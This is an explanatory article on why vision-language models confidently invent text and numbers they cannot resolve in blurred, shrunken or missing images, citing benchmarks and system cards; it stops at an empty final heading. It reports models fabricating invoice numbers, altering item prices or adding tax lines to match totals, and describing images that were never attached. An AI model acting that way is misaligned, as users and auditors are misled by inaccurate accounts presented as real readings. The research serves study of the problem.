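# Confident confabulation when vision-language models cannot resolve image content

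## What a vision-language model gets from a blurred or shrunken image

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. Examples include Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's GPT models and open models such as Qwen. People use them to transcribe documents, pull amounts out of receipts, read signs and answer questions about photographs. When the part of a picture that matters is too blurred, small, dark or covered to make out, a vision-language model often names a specific word or number as fluently as it would for a clear image, whereas a careful person would say they can't make it out. Confabulation means giving a specific answer as if it were read from the image when the image, as the model received it, does not support that answer.

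The phrase "as the model received it" matters because the model often receives a different image from the one on the user's screen.

### From photograph to visual tokens

The service that hosts a model usually shrinks a large photo before software cuts it into small squares called patches. A neural network called the vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers. A smaller network, the projector, converts those lists into visual tokens, which are units of picture in the form the language model uses for words. The language model processes these tokens together with the words of the question. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026), a study of reading blurred text, describes this as the standard recipe.

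The grid can be coarse. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels and turns it into 24 × 24 = 576 tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), so each token represents a square 14 pixels wide. Commercial services now process images at much higher resolution. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude divides images into patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and each image uses ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉ tokens, rounding up each division. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens, while earlier models accept up to 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. By default, the service scales down images that exceed either limit.

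The token limit is easier to overlook than the limit on side length. In Anthropic's example, an A4 page is scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are under 1,568 pixels, but the page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, which is too many under the older limits, so it is shrunk to 924 by 1,307 pixels.

### A receipt, shrunk

A photo of a till receipt might be 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, with the digits of the total 20 pixels tall and 12 wide. A user who zooms in on a phone can read the total, 47.80. If the service resizes the photo to 1,000 pixels wide, the model receives only the smaller copy, in which every length is a quarter of the original. Each digit is now 5 pixels tall and 3 wide, so it covers 15 pixels instead of 240. A 28-pixel patch has room for nine such digits side by side, so one token may have to represent the whole total and part of the lines above and below it. At this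 size, a 7 and a 1 differ only in the shade of two or three pixels.

A reduction of this size is realistic. Under OpenAI's published rules for several of its older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, this photo shrinks to 1,024 by 768 pixels. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out what newer services do to a photo with the same original dimensions. The digit heights below are calculated in proportion to the resized images.

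| Service and setting | Image the model receives | Height of a 20-pixel digit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, older limits | 1,270 × 952 | about 6 pixels |
| OpenAI, "high" | 1,824 × 1,368 | about 9 pixels |
| Claude, newer limits | 2,212 × 1,659 | about 11 pixels |
| Gemini, default | about 2,300 on the long side (estimated) | about 11 to 12 pixels |
| OpenAI, "auto" | 4,000 × 3,000 | 20 pixels |

Whether a model can read text 5 pixels high depends on how clean the print is. Vohra and Xu tested seven models on random five-character codes printed in black on a white label. When the image was small and the services left it nearly or wholly intact, every model read half the codes at a letter height of 6 pixels or less. Tang and Shin found a similar limit of about 5 pixels for clean digital text. But in phone videos of packaging, books and other household objects, accuracy began to fall at around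 20 pixels. A 5-pixel digit on crumpled thermal paper is therefore far below the size at which reading becomes unreliable in real photos.

There is good evidence that resizing itself makes text harder to read. On the larger test images, Claude's newer limits keep 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older ones, so if shrinking were the only cause, text would have to be 1.74 times larger under the older limits to be equally readable. Vohra and Xu measured ratios of 1.73 and 1.78 for two Claude models on the largest image, but only about 1.55 on the next size down. But shrinking does not explain all of the difficulty. Qwen's host did not resize images at three of the four sizes tested, yet the text size Qwen needed still grew from 5.4 to 9 pixels across them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the detail of small characters can also be lost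 in the layers between the vision encoder and the language model.

### No output reserved for "unreadable"

Once the visual tokens are in place, the language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the text so far. In the simplest setting, it then picks the most likely token. The goal is to find the text *y* that maximizes P(*y* | *I*, *p*), where *I* is the image and *p* is the prompt.

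This procedure has no separate output for "unreadable". The model generates "I can't make out the total" like any other text, and only if it gives those words a higher probability than the first digit of some amount. Blurred digits still produce visual tokens, and the model still assigns a probability to every possible amount based on those tokens and its language prior, which is what it expects the text to be before it uses the image.

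Models can and do report that they cannot read an image. When Vohra and Xu shrank their random codes to less than half the readable size, no model claimed to have read the code in more than 14% of cases. Random codes are a favourable test, though, because no particular string is a plausible guess, whereas many amounts are plausible for a receipt total.

### Three ways to lose a digit

Suppose the total cannot be read from the visual tokens. What the model ought to reply depends on where the information went.

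The total on a receipt may never have been in the photo, because the user cut off the bottom or a thumb covered the number completely. No image processing can recover it from that file, so the model should decline, preferably with the reason. *VB* (Tripathi, 2026), a benchmark about what is visible in a photograph, requires a reason code with each refusal because the remedy depends on the cause. The user would need to turn the camera if the evidence is outside the frame, move the obstacle if something hides it, or step closer if it is too small to read.

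The photo may instead hold the total in damaged form. Such damage is called degradation, and it can come from blur, darkness, noise, fog, compression, downsampling or an object covering part of the text. Some information survives, and context can sometimes supply the rest. Tang and Shin observe that "Nutrition Facts" is almost always followed by "Calories". After training on blurred video frames, their larger model read 70% of the words correctly, up from 61%. Surrounding words help much less with a name, a date or an amount. For the total, the model should hedge by giving the 47, saying that the cents could be 30 or 80, and leaving the choice to someone who can check. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) tests for a similar reply. Each question asks about one visible feature of an object and one detail that is on the object but impossible to discern. The correct answer gives the feature and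 the photographic reason for withholding the detail.

In the receipt example, the digits were legible in the original photo, but resizing destroyed them. The original file still contains the answer, so the model should ask for a crop instead of simply refusing. A strip 900 pixels wide around the total is within every size limit in the table, and its digits reach the model 20 pixels tall. Enlarging the shrunken copy does not recover the digits. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) prove in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* that interpolating the image the model received, or drawing grids and marks on it, adds no information about the objects in it, whereas a crop from the original can restore what resizing removed.

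Vohra and Xu looked at how models respond in roughly this situation. They selected multiple-choice questions about real photos that a model got right when it received the photo in tiles and wrong when it received the photo whole. The detail was in the file but most likely didn't reach the model when the photo was sent whole. Some of these cases are luck, and tiles also help by making objects fill more of the view. Claude and Gemini models chose "not enough detail to tell" about half the time. Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer to 43% to 48% of all these questions, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude models.

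A model has little information for distinguishing a degraded photo from a shrunken one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI passes the file's metadata to the model, so a sharp photo reduced to 1,000 pixels and a mediocre one taken at that size can look much the same. Asking for a closer picture is sensible in both cases. The software that calls the model is better able to tell them apart because it has the original file and can calculate how much the image will be reduced before sending it.

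Vision-language models seldom ask for a better image when they cannot see the answer. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on images in which an obstacle, a poor angle or low quality hid the answer. Each model could answer, abstain or request a change, such as moving the obstacle. GPT-5.2 made an average of 0.2 requests per question. Some older models made more, but De Min and colleagues attribute the differences they examined to less frequent abstention, not to a better grasp of what was missing.

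### Which errors count

A question is unanswerable when its answer cannot be determined from the image. *MMOOC* (2026), a benchmark that includes such questions, lists their visual causes as images that are blurry, occluded, low-resolution, incomplete or too small. Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the image does not show enough. Over-abstention means declining a question that the image does answer. It is the obvious risk of making a model more cautious, because a model can avoid all confabulation by refusing every question.

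Under these definitions, whether a question is answerable depends on which copy of the image a tester checks. The receipt question is answerable from the user's file but not from the 1,000-pixel copy the model received. A tester who looks at the file will therefore mark "I can't read the total" as over-abstention, although it is the honest reply given that copy. Testers can legitimately judge the whole service against the file or the model against the copy, but a score that mixes the two means very little. Yao and colleagues instead count an abstention as unnecessary if the model would have answered correctly, which ties the term to the model's ability and means a lucky guess can count against a refusal. By the definition used here, a number the model could not have read is a confabulation even if it is right.

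Misreading legible text and confabulating text that the model cannot resolve are different errors and need different remedies. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) collects examples of misreading from clean pages, such as a conversion rate of 26% that comes out as 20% and a software timeout made ten times longer by an extra digit. Because the text was legible, the model should have read it correctly, and a refusal would also have been a mistake. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, make a similar distinction for transcription. They class reading an "e" as a "c" in damaged print as a recognition error, and a word that fits the context but has no visual evidence behind it as a hallucination, the broader term that most of the literature uses. The distinction is harder to make when the image is blurred. For a smudged 7 transcribed as 1, a workable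 test is whether a careful person could read the digit from the same pixels that the model received.

The other related error is naming an object that is absent from a clear image, such as a dog in a photo of an empty kitchen. Several well-known hallucination benchmarks measure this. The image in these tests shows that the object is absent, so the right answer is "no". An image with an unreadable total doesn't show what the amount is, so a model can do well on absent objects and still invent amounts. Tripathi's distinction between "present" and "visible" describes this difference, since a serial number can be present on a device even when the photo does not show what it is.

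### Why a plausible number is hard to catch

Optical character recognition (OCR), the older technology for turning images of text into characters, tends to fail more visibly than vision-language models do. Across all the sharp and blurred frames in Tang and Shin's videos, the OCR program Tesseract scored 0.16 on a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.73 for their smaller vision-language model. Tesseract's output was too poor to be mistaken for a transcript. In *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026), an approximate breakdown of errors puts omitted text at 47.7% for Tesseract and 11.9% for vision-language models, which invent more text. One possible reason, given in *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), is that the recognition task constrains the length and alphabet of an older program's output more tightly, while a vision-language model generates open-ended text.

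Readers are likely to notice a wrong receipt total transcribed as "4/.8O", but not one transcribed as "41.80", which no spelling checker will flag either. Older software can also make errors this hard to see by swapping one digit for another, so vision-language models differ from it only in degree. But they are also right more often, which gives readers less reason to check. On 175 scanned pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship, Gardella and colleagues measured a median character error rate of 1.72% for the best vision-language model and 11.86% for Tesseract. They had told the general-purpose models to write "[ilegible]" for unreadable text, but in a region with no recoverable text, most of the models they show wrote plausible words instead, which differed from model to model.

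Checking that the figures add up may not expose the error either. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, tested models on a benchmark of about 10,000 real receipts and tickets. Where a document showed no invoice number, Gemini 3 Pro often made up a credible one. Models, Gemini in particular, also sometimes changed an item's price or added a nonexistent tax line so that the items would sum to the total.

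## Why models guess at what they cannot read

A model may write 41.80 for an unreadable total for two reasons. Its language prior makes some amounts likely even when the pixels carry little information, and its training may have rewarded it for giving an amount instead of declining. The prior helps determine which wrong answer the model gives, while the reward affects whether it answers at all. For images, the evidence about the prior is much better than the evidence about the reward.

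### Combining pixels with context

Suppose a blurred digit on a receipt is either a 3 or an 8. The pixels favour 8 by 2 to 1, which means that a printed 8 would produce this blur twice as often as a printed 3. The context favours 3 by 10 to 1, perhaps because the item prices add up to a total with a 3 in that place. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the two ratios:

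P(3 | *I*, *c*) / P(8 | *I*, *c*) = [P(*I* | 3) / P(*I* | 8)] × [P(3 | *c*) / P(8 | *c*)] = 1/2 × 10 = 5

In this formula, *I* is the image and *c* is the surrounding text. The odds are 5 to 1 in favour of 3, a probability of 5/6, or about 83%. A model that always picks the most likely token writes 3, although the pixels look more like an 8.

The model also writes the 3 without any mark of doubt. The character looks the same in the transcript whether the odds in its favor were 5 to 1 or 5,000 to 1. The software computes the 83% probability while producing the answer, but a user normally sees only the digit. Over many digits like this one, a sixth would be wrong.

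Training adjusts a vision-language model to predict the next token from the image and text together. The model does not work through Bayes' rule in separate steps, but if it predicted perfectly, it would arrive at the same odds, so the rule is a standard for judging real models. If the blur wipes out the digit completely, the pixels favour neither reading and the odds stay at the 10 to 1 set by the context. If the digit is sharp, the pixels might favour 8 by 10,000 to 1, and the model should write 8 at odds of 1,000 to 1.

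So context should rarely overrule clear print. Researchers can therefore isolate the prior by showing models clear but unexpected text. A model that writes the expected word anyway is either giving the context too much weight or getting less from the page than a human reader does.

### Legible text that models rewrite

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, an Amazon study, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in web texts and rendered the texts as 1,455 clean single pages in English, Chinese and Korean. They scrambled the inner letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd", and put random letters or letters of similar shape into others. They prompted general-purpose models to extract all the text and counted the altered text as the correct answer.

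The researchers measured the word error rate of 15 systems, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words on the page. They also checked how often the systems' errors on altered words restored the original word. The table gives the English results for eight of the systems.

| System | Type | Largest rise in word error rate (percentage points) | Share of errors on scrambled words that restored the original |
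|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | general-purpose model | 0.23 | 0% |
| docTR | conventional OCR | 0.45 | 0% |
| Tesseract | conventional OCR | 0.72 | 0% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | vision-language model for OCR | 0.84 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | general-purpose model | 1.98 | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | general-purpose model | 2.29 | 27% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | vision-language model for OCR | 3.42 | 59% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | general-purpose model | 6.90 | 46% |

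Lee and colleagues conclude that a stronger language prior produces more rewriting. That is hard to reconcile with Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model that presumably has a strong prior for English yet restored no scrambled words. Whether a model overrides clear print apparently depends on how much weight the prior gets relative to the pixels, not only on the prior's strength.

To test when models rewrite words, the researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, to read it. The model copied 96.4% of unaltered words exactly, but only 69.2% of scrambled words and 62.8% of words with lookalike letters. It restored the original word for 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of those with lookalike letters, but never for random letters, which resemble no real word. Restoration was most common for short words. The model restored 7.6% to 10%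 of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. Most of its other errors were only a letter or two away from the printed text, so the prior explains only part of the drop in accuracy.

In one early layer, the model gave scrambled words about twice as much attention (the weight a layer places on a part of the input) as it gave the originals, so it had not overlooked them. It restored the original word almost only when its activations, the model's internal numbers, stayed close to those for the unaltered word. Of 20 scrambled words that it restored, 19 were in the quarter with the most similar activations. Lee and colleagues infer that this similarity determines whether the model rewrites a word. However, they measured it in the last layer, just before the model produces its first token, so similar activations may only mean that the model is already going to write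 the original word.

Part of the rewriting came from how the models interpreted the task. When the prompt warned of typos and told two Qwen models to correct nothing, the extra errors on altered pages fell by roughly 30% to 50%. The warning also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

Models make the same kind of error with photographs of signs. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (NeurIPS 2025), Shu, Lin and colleagues changed "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa", and models still answered with the original words. The researchers then built a benchmark of 1,740 samples rich in isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. GPT-4o (2024) scored 45.3, while people scored 96.8. A bias toward familiar text does not explain the whole gap, because many of the photos also have low contrast, odd fonts or covered letters.

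Shu and colleagues found more direct evidence inside two models. They compared the probabilities of the wrong and right tokens at each layer, and some intermediate layers favoured the right token more than others did. Layers that attended more to the part of the image with the text favoured the wrong token less, with rank correlations between −0.68 and −0.80. They then mixed a 10% share of the activations from the most text-focused layer into the last one. Scores on their benchmark rose by 5.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 4.1 for Mini-Monkey, but only 0.6 for LLaVA-NeXT, which is weaker at reading text. In at least the first two models, some of the correct reading was present but got lost before the output.

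*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) gives an example of a model's output depending on both the pixels and the model's prior. The researchers replaced several words with absurd ones in a sentence about a magazine called the Speaker. DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model for transcription, turned the clearly printed "Squeaker" into "Square" and "rebound" into "rebroadcast". Both outputs are real words that begin with the same letters as the printed ones. The model was not reciting a memorised text, because the original sentence had "Speaker" and "repeated" in those places.

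Strengthening a model's language skills can bring out such errors. *LinguDistill* (2026) trained a small vision-language model to recover language ability from a teacher model, then examined 172 examples that the new model got wrong and an ordinary version got right. The new model often turned non-words into real words. On one receipt, it gave the total as 13.40, a subtotal from a different row, instead of 14.20. These examples show how a stronger language prior can cause errors, but they include only cases where the new model did worse, so they don't establish whether the prior did more harm than good overall.

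Models should misread codes and reference numbers most often, because context doesn't help predict them. Lee and colleagues tested this on 150 real documents containing Amazon's ten-character product codes. Small vision-language models that extracted the codes directly from page images had a median F1 score of 68.6% (F1 penalizes both missed and wrong codes). Systems that first transcribed the page and passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median of 93.5%. The comparison probably overstates the reading problem, since the second group also used a much more capable model to pick out the codes.

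### How much an error owes to the image

These results could also have another explanation, which is that strange letter sequences may be harder for a model to read, whatever text it predicts. *Reading or Guessing?*, the study of Ancient Greek and Arabic printed editions, addresses this in two steps.

The researchers first rendered pages with altered text and gave them to five open vision-language models and two conventional OCR programs, Tesseract and Kraken. They measured the median rise in character error rate, the character-level equivalent of word error rate. When they shuffled the order of intact words, this rise was at most 0.62 percentage points in Greek and 1.65 in Arabic. Shuffling letters across words raised the vision-language models' error rates by 12.6 to 42.5 points in Greek and 10.6 to 26.2 in Arabic, compared with 2.8 to 6.1 and 2.5 to 5.7 for the conventional programs. If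 the prior is responsible, it affects mainly spelling and much less sentence structure. The researchers acknowledge that plain difficulty with unfamiliar sequences could produce the same pattern.

They therefore went on to measure how much each token in a transcription depended on the image. They fed a model its own transcription of a real scanned page twice, once with the image and once without, and compared the probability of each token *t*:

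gain(*t*) = log P(*t* | image, prompt) − log P(*t* | prompt)

A gain near zero means the model would have given the token about the same probability without the image. The 3 in the worked example would have a slightly negative gain, even though the model writes it. The image lowers its probability from 10/11 with context alone to 5/6, a difference of about −0.09 in natural logarithms.

On the Greek pages, the researchers compared wrong words with slips that kept the right letter but changed an accent or a letter variant. For olmOCR-2-7B, the median gain was 0.17 for wrong words and 1.40 for slips, which means the image made a typical token in a wrong word only about 1.2 times as likely, but made a typical slip about 4 times as likely. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, with a median gain of 1.97 for wrong words and 1.30 for slips. The smaller Qwen3-VL-2B showed no clear difference.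 In Arabic, wrong words had the lower median gain in all three models, though the researchers did not treat this as a tested result.

A model that writes a fluent wrong word may therefore still have used the image. In its Greek errors, Qwen3-VL-8B seems to have used the pixels to narrow the choice to certain words, then picked the wrong one. The low-gain errors of olmOCR-2-7B are closer to pure guesses from context. A reader who has only the transcript cannot tell these two kinds of error apart.

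### What accuracy-only grading rewards

The prior can explain why a model writes 3 instead of 8, but not why it writes a digit at all when it could write "I can't read this digit".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. Under accuracy-only grading, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are:

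Guess: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Abstain: 0

If a grader gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever *p*, the probability that the guess is correct, is above zero. If the cents on a receipt are equally likely to be 30 or 80, a guess earns half a point on average. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. This holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. If the grader penalized wrong answers, guessing would no longer always be better.

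Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. None of the ten mainly tests how well models read images.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the argument for general readers, shows how much counting only right answers can distort a ranking. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Counting only right answers puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

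The same grading can make a useful remedy look harmful. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They tested a remedy in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This reduced wrong answers for every model, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy would reject the remedy.

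These experiments show that accuracy-only grading favours guessing, but they don't measure how much it has caused models to guess. To argue that it has, Kalai and colleagues rely on the claim that developers optimise for benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and training methods. This is plausible, but gpt-5-thinking-mini's 52% abstention rate shows that developers can also train models to abstain while accuracy leaderboards exist.

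Guessing begins before grading, in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that pretraining on even error-free text leads to false statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The rate of these errors is at least roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in the training data. Something similar would apply to transcription. If a training set pairs every blurred page with its true text, the model learns to write likely text for a blur, because the set has no example in which the right output is "illegible".

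### Whether the argument holds for images

Common scores for transcription reward guessing. Word error rate counts one error for either a wrong word or an omitted one, so guessing at a word can't worsen the score. Character error rate can reward guessing more than accuracy scoring does, because a wrong guess can score better than an omission. If the true total is 47.80, a model that writes 47.30 makes one character error. Omitting the total counts as five errors, and writing "[illegible]" counts as eleven unless the scoring software treats that mark specially.

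Tests designed to expose guessing can have the same flaw. Half of Shu and colleagues' benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions with at least one correct option and at most three wrong ones, so a blind guess has a reasonable chance of scoring. As Gardella and colleagues point out, many transcription benchmarks also consist mostly of clean, modern documents, so a higher score may partly reflect better prediction of ordinary language.

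The incentive is therefore present in image tests, but its effect on models is less certain. *HumblePRM* (2026) provides a partial test. The researchers trained a vision-language model by rewarding either its final decision alone or each step of its reasoning. On 1,200 questions with clear images, the two rewards produced the same improvement. On 931 questions with ambiguous images, they counted how often the model declined to answer, citing insufficient visual evidence. Before this training, the rate was 48.66%. Rewarding only the final decision left it at 48.34%, a difference of three questions, while rewarding the steps raised it to 61.55%.

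The number of questions declined fell by only three, which fits the claim that rewarding outcomes does little to teach a model when to decline. If such a reward pushed models strongly towards guessing, the drop should have been larger. *HumblePRM* attributes the result to the reward for the final decision, which cannot distinguish a model that missed the ambiguity from one that recognised it and answered anyway. However, the ambiguous questions came from a safety benchmark, and the final-decision reward may have differed from the plain accuracy score in Kalai's argument.

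Differences between models are indirect evidence that training rewards guessing. Vohra and Xu tested models on details that probably never reached them, and Gemini models gave confident wrong answers several times as often as Claude models did. Missing pixels alone can't explain a gap that large, and differences in training are a likely cause, although the test does not show which part of training is responsible. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) measures the gap between how often models judge a question unanswerable when asked outright and how often they decline it when asked to answer. A reward for guessing would tend to produce such a gap.

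Models have evidently not learned to guess at everything. Under accuracy-only grading, guessing at a random five-character code beats abstaining, even though the guess has almost no chance of being right. Yet the models in Vohra and Xu's test seldom claimed to have read codes that were far too small. They guess much more readily when the context makes some answer plausible, so the two causes probably work together.

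### When filling in from context is right

Context is still useful to a model. In the worked example, 3 is the best single answer because it is right five times out of six. A model that used only the pixels would write 8 and be right only one time in six. Gardella and colleagues note that using context has helped vision-language models achieve the best results on many transcription benchmarks.

In some respects models use too little prior knowledge. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut up and recombined the characters of 100 Chinese idioms. They also overlaid the two halves of 100 eight-letter English words, one half in red and the other in green. Ten human readers could read all of them. The best model, GPT-5, recognised 20% of the English words, and no model got more than 5.2% of the idioms exactly right. One version of the prompt included the hint that the image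 showed a four-character Chinese idiom, which rules out almost all strings of characters. Even with that hint, the best score was 5%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models rely too little on knowledge of how writing is put together. The newest models they tested date from 2025, but the finding is a reason not to assume that models simply rely too much on prior knowledge. The same kind of model can rely too heavily on common spellings and also fail to use a hint that would have solved the problem.

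The Greek and Arabic experiments are also evidence against simply weakening the prior, since neither less reliance on context nor more was better in both languages. *Reading or Guessing?* tests M3ID, which weakens the influence of context by subtracting part of the score each token would get without the image. M3ID lowered the character error rates of the two Qwen3-VL models by 1.06 and 1.73 percentage points in Greek but raised them by 7.76 and 2.91 points in Arabic. The researchers also tried relying more on context by having Qwen3-VL-8B correct finished transcripts without seeing the pages. This improved the results of four of seven systems in Greek and worsened those of six of seven in Arabic.

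Whether filling in helps also depends on what the reader needs. Someone searching a blurred newspaper for articles on a topic is better off with likely words than with gaps. Lee and colleagues accept that rewriting can repair genuine errors, but name legal documents, medical records and historical manuscripts as cases where the reader may need exactly what is on the page. The same applies to a receipt total if an accountant compares it with the item prices to catch mistakes. If the model worked out the total from those prices, the two will agree even when the printed total is wrong, and the comparison won't catch the error.

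## Test first with no image at all

A correct answer does not prove that a model read the image if the model could have worked out a likely answer from context. The easiest check is to send the same question without the image, which takes one extra call per question. The reply shows whether the model reports that the image is missing and whether it can answer from the question's wording alone.

The question "What currency is this receipt from a Paris café in?" can't show whether a model can read the photo, because the model will say euros whether the photo is sharp, illegible or missing. "What is the total?" is a better test question because its wording doesn't suggest an amount, so any amount the model gives without a photo is a confabulation.

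### How often models describe a picture that isn't there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran this check on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several related versions. They wrote 200 open-ended questions, called Phantom-0, with ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates and handwriting. They sent each question through an API with no image and no further instructions. They added "Answer based on the image" only to questions that also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon.

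GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. Asadi and colleagues call a reply a mirage if it did neither. Every model produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. It also gave 98 as the exact number of people in a crowd. With no microscope slide to examine, GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

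Small additions to the prompt raised the mirage rate. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rate sharply. A tester who copies a standard evaluation prompt may therefore measure the effect of the prompt as much as the model's usual behaviour.

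The judge's rule is loose. It counts any reply without a caveat as a mirage, even if the reply describes nothing, but does not count a reply that invents a whole scene and adds "possibly". The examples leave little doubt that models often invent images, but the exact rate depends on how the judge defines a mirage.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a nonexistent skin photo, heart trace, brain scan, chest X-ray and pathology slide, 200 times each. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and heart attack and melanoma were among the most common. The prompts stated that one image was attached, so the test shows how the model responds to a false claim about an upload. It doesn't show how often the model would invent a melanoma without that claim.

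### Developers' own tests

A similar test at OpenAI gave a much lower figure for GPT-5. The model's system card, published in August 2025, describes removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. OpenAI classed 87% of replies from o3, its previous reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 9% from gpt-5-thinking.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by removing important content from users' requests, such as the image a question was about, and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. The 9% is therefore good evidence that a developer can teach a model to report a missing image, but weaker evidence about problems that the training did not cover.

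The two tests also used different questions. Asadi and colleagues ran some versions with little or no reasoning, while OpenAI tested a reasoning model. OpenAI also counted only the replies it classed as deceptive, not every reply without a caveat. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, repeats the CharXiv test and counts how often a model attempts an answer. It reports results separately for prompts with strict and lenient rules about output format.

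| Model | Attempted an answer, strict output rules | Attempted an answer, lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.1-thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| gpt-5.2-thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 9%, because attempting an answer is a different measure from deception. The rate still rose sharply between the two models under either set of rules. OpenAI attributes part of the rise to prompts such as "Only output an integer", where the newer model followed the format instead of declining. That can't be the whole explanation, since the rate also rose by 20 points under lenient rules. Meanwhile, the deception rate in ordinary user traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a developer's overall honesty figure is a poor guide to this failure.

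Output rules matter when extracting data from documents. Software that reads receipts, for example, often requires a number for the total, which leaves the model no way to indicate that the photo is missing. A tester should run the check with the real system's output format, then again with one that permits "cannot read".

Later system cards don't continue the series. The text of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a check for deception on conversations typical of real use, but no missing-image test. It does report that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at seeking context when information may be missing, in a test of health conversations.

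Anthropic has also tested Claude on missing inputs that were not necessarily images. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders. The model avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of them, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to "hallucinate inputs", but this finding comes from a general audit of behaviour, and the card lists no separate test of missing inputs. Testers who want a current figure for images will have to measure it themselves.

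### When the question gives the answer away

The same check can expose weak questions in a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six image and video benchmarks, with and without the visual material, and computed a mirage score for each model and benchmark:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

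Lucky guesses account for some of these scores. The 430 questions in VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, all have yes-or-no answers. A model that got 75% right with images would have a mirage score of about 67% if it guessed at random without them. The prompts also required an answer to every question, so these scores don't measure whether a model would have reported the missing image.

Models can score above chance without images. MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, offers options A to E, so random guesses would be right about 20% of the time. GPT-5.1 got 44% of the questions right without images (456 of 1,042) and 61.5% with them. By Asadi and colleagues' counts, Gemini 3 Pro got 32% right without images and gained another 37 points with them. This contradicts their claim that every model got more from the text of every benchmark than the images added.

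A text-only model can even rank first on a benchmark of image questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, without the images. ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. On held-out questions, the model outperformed every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that looked like those of a model that had seen the X-ray.

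The small model had learned from the benchmark's own training questions, and patterns in how those questions were written carried over to the test questions. Its score therefore does not mean that it knows more radiology. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The result shows that a model can score highly on ReXVQA without looking at any X-rays.

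### Asking for an answer or asking for a guess

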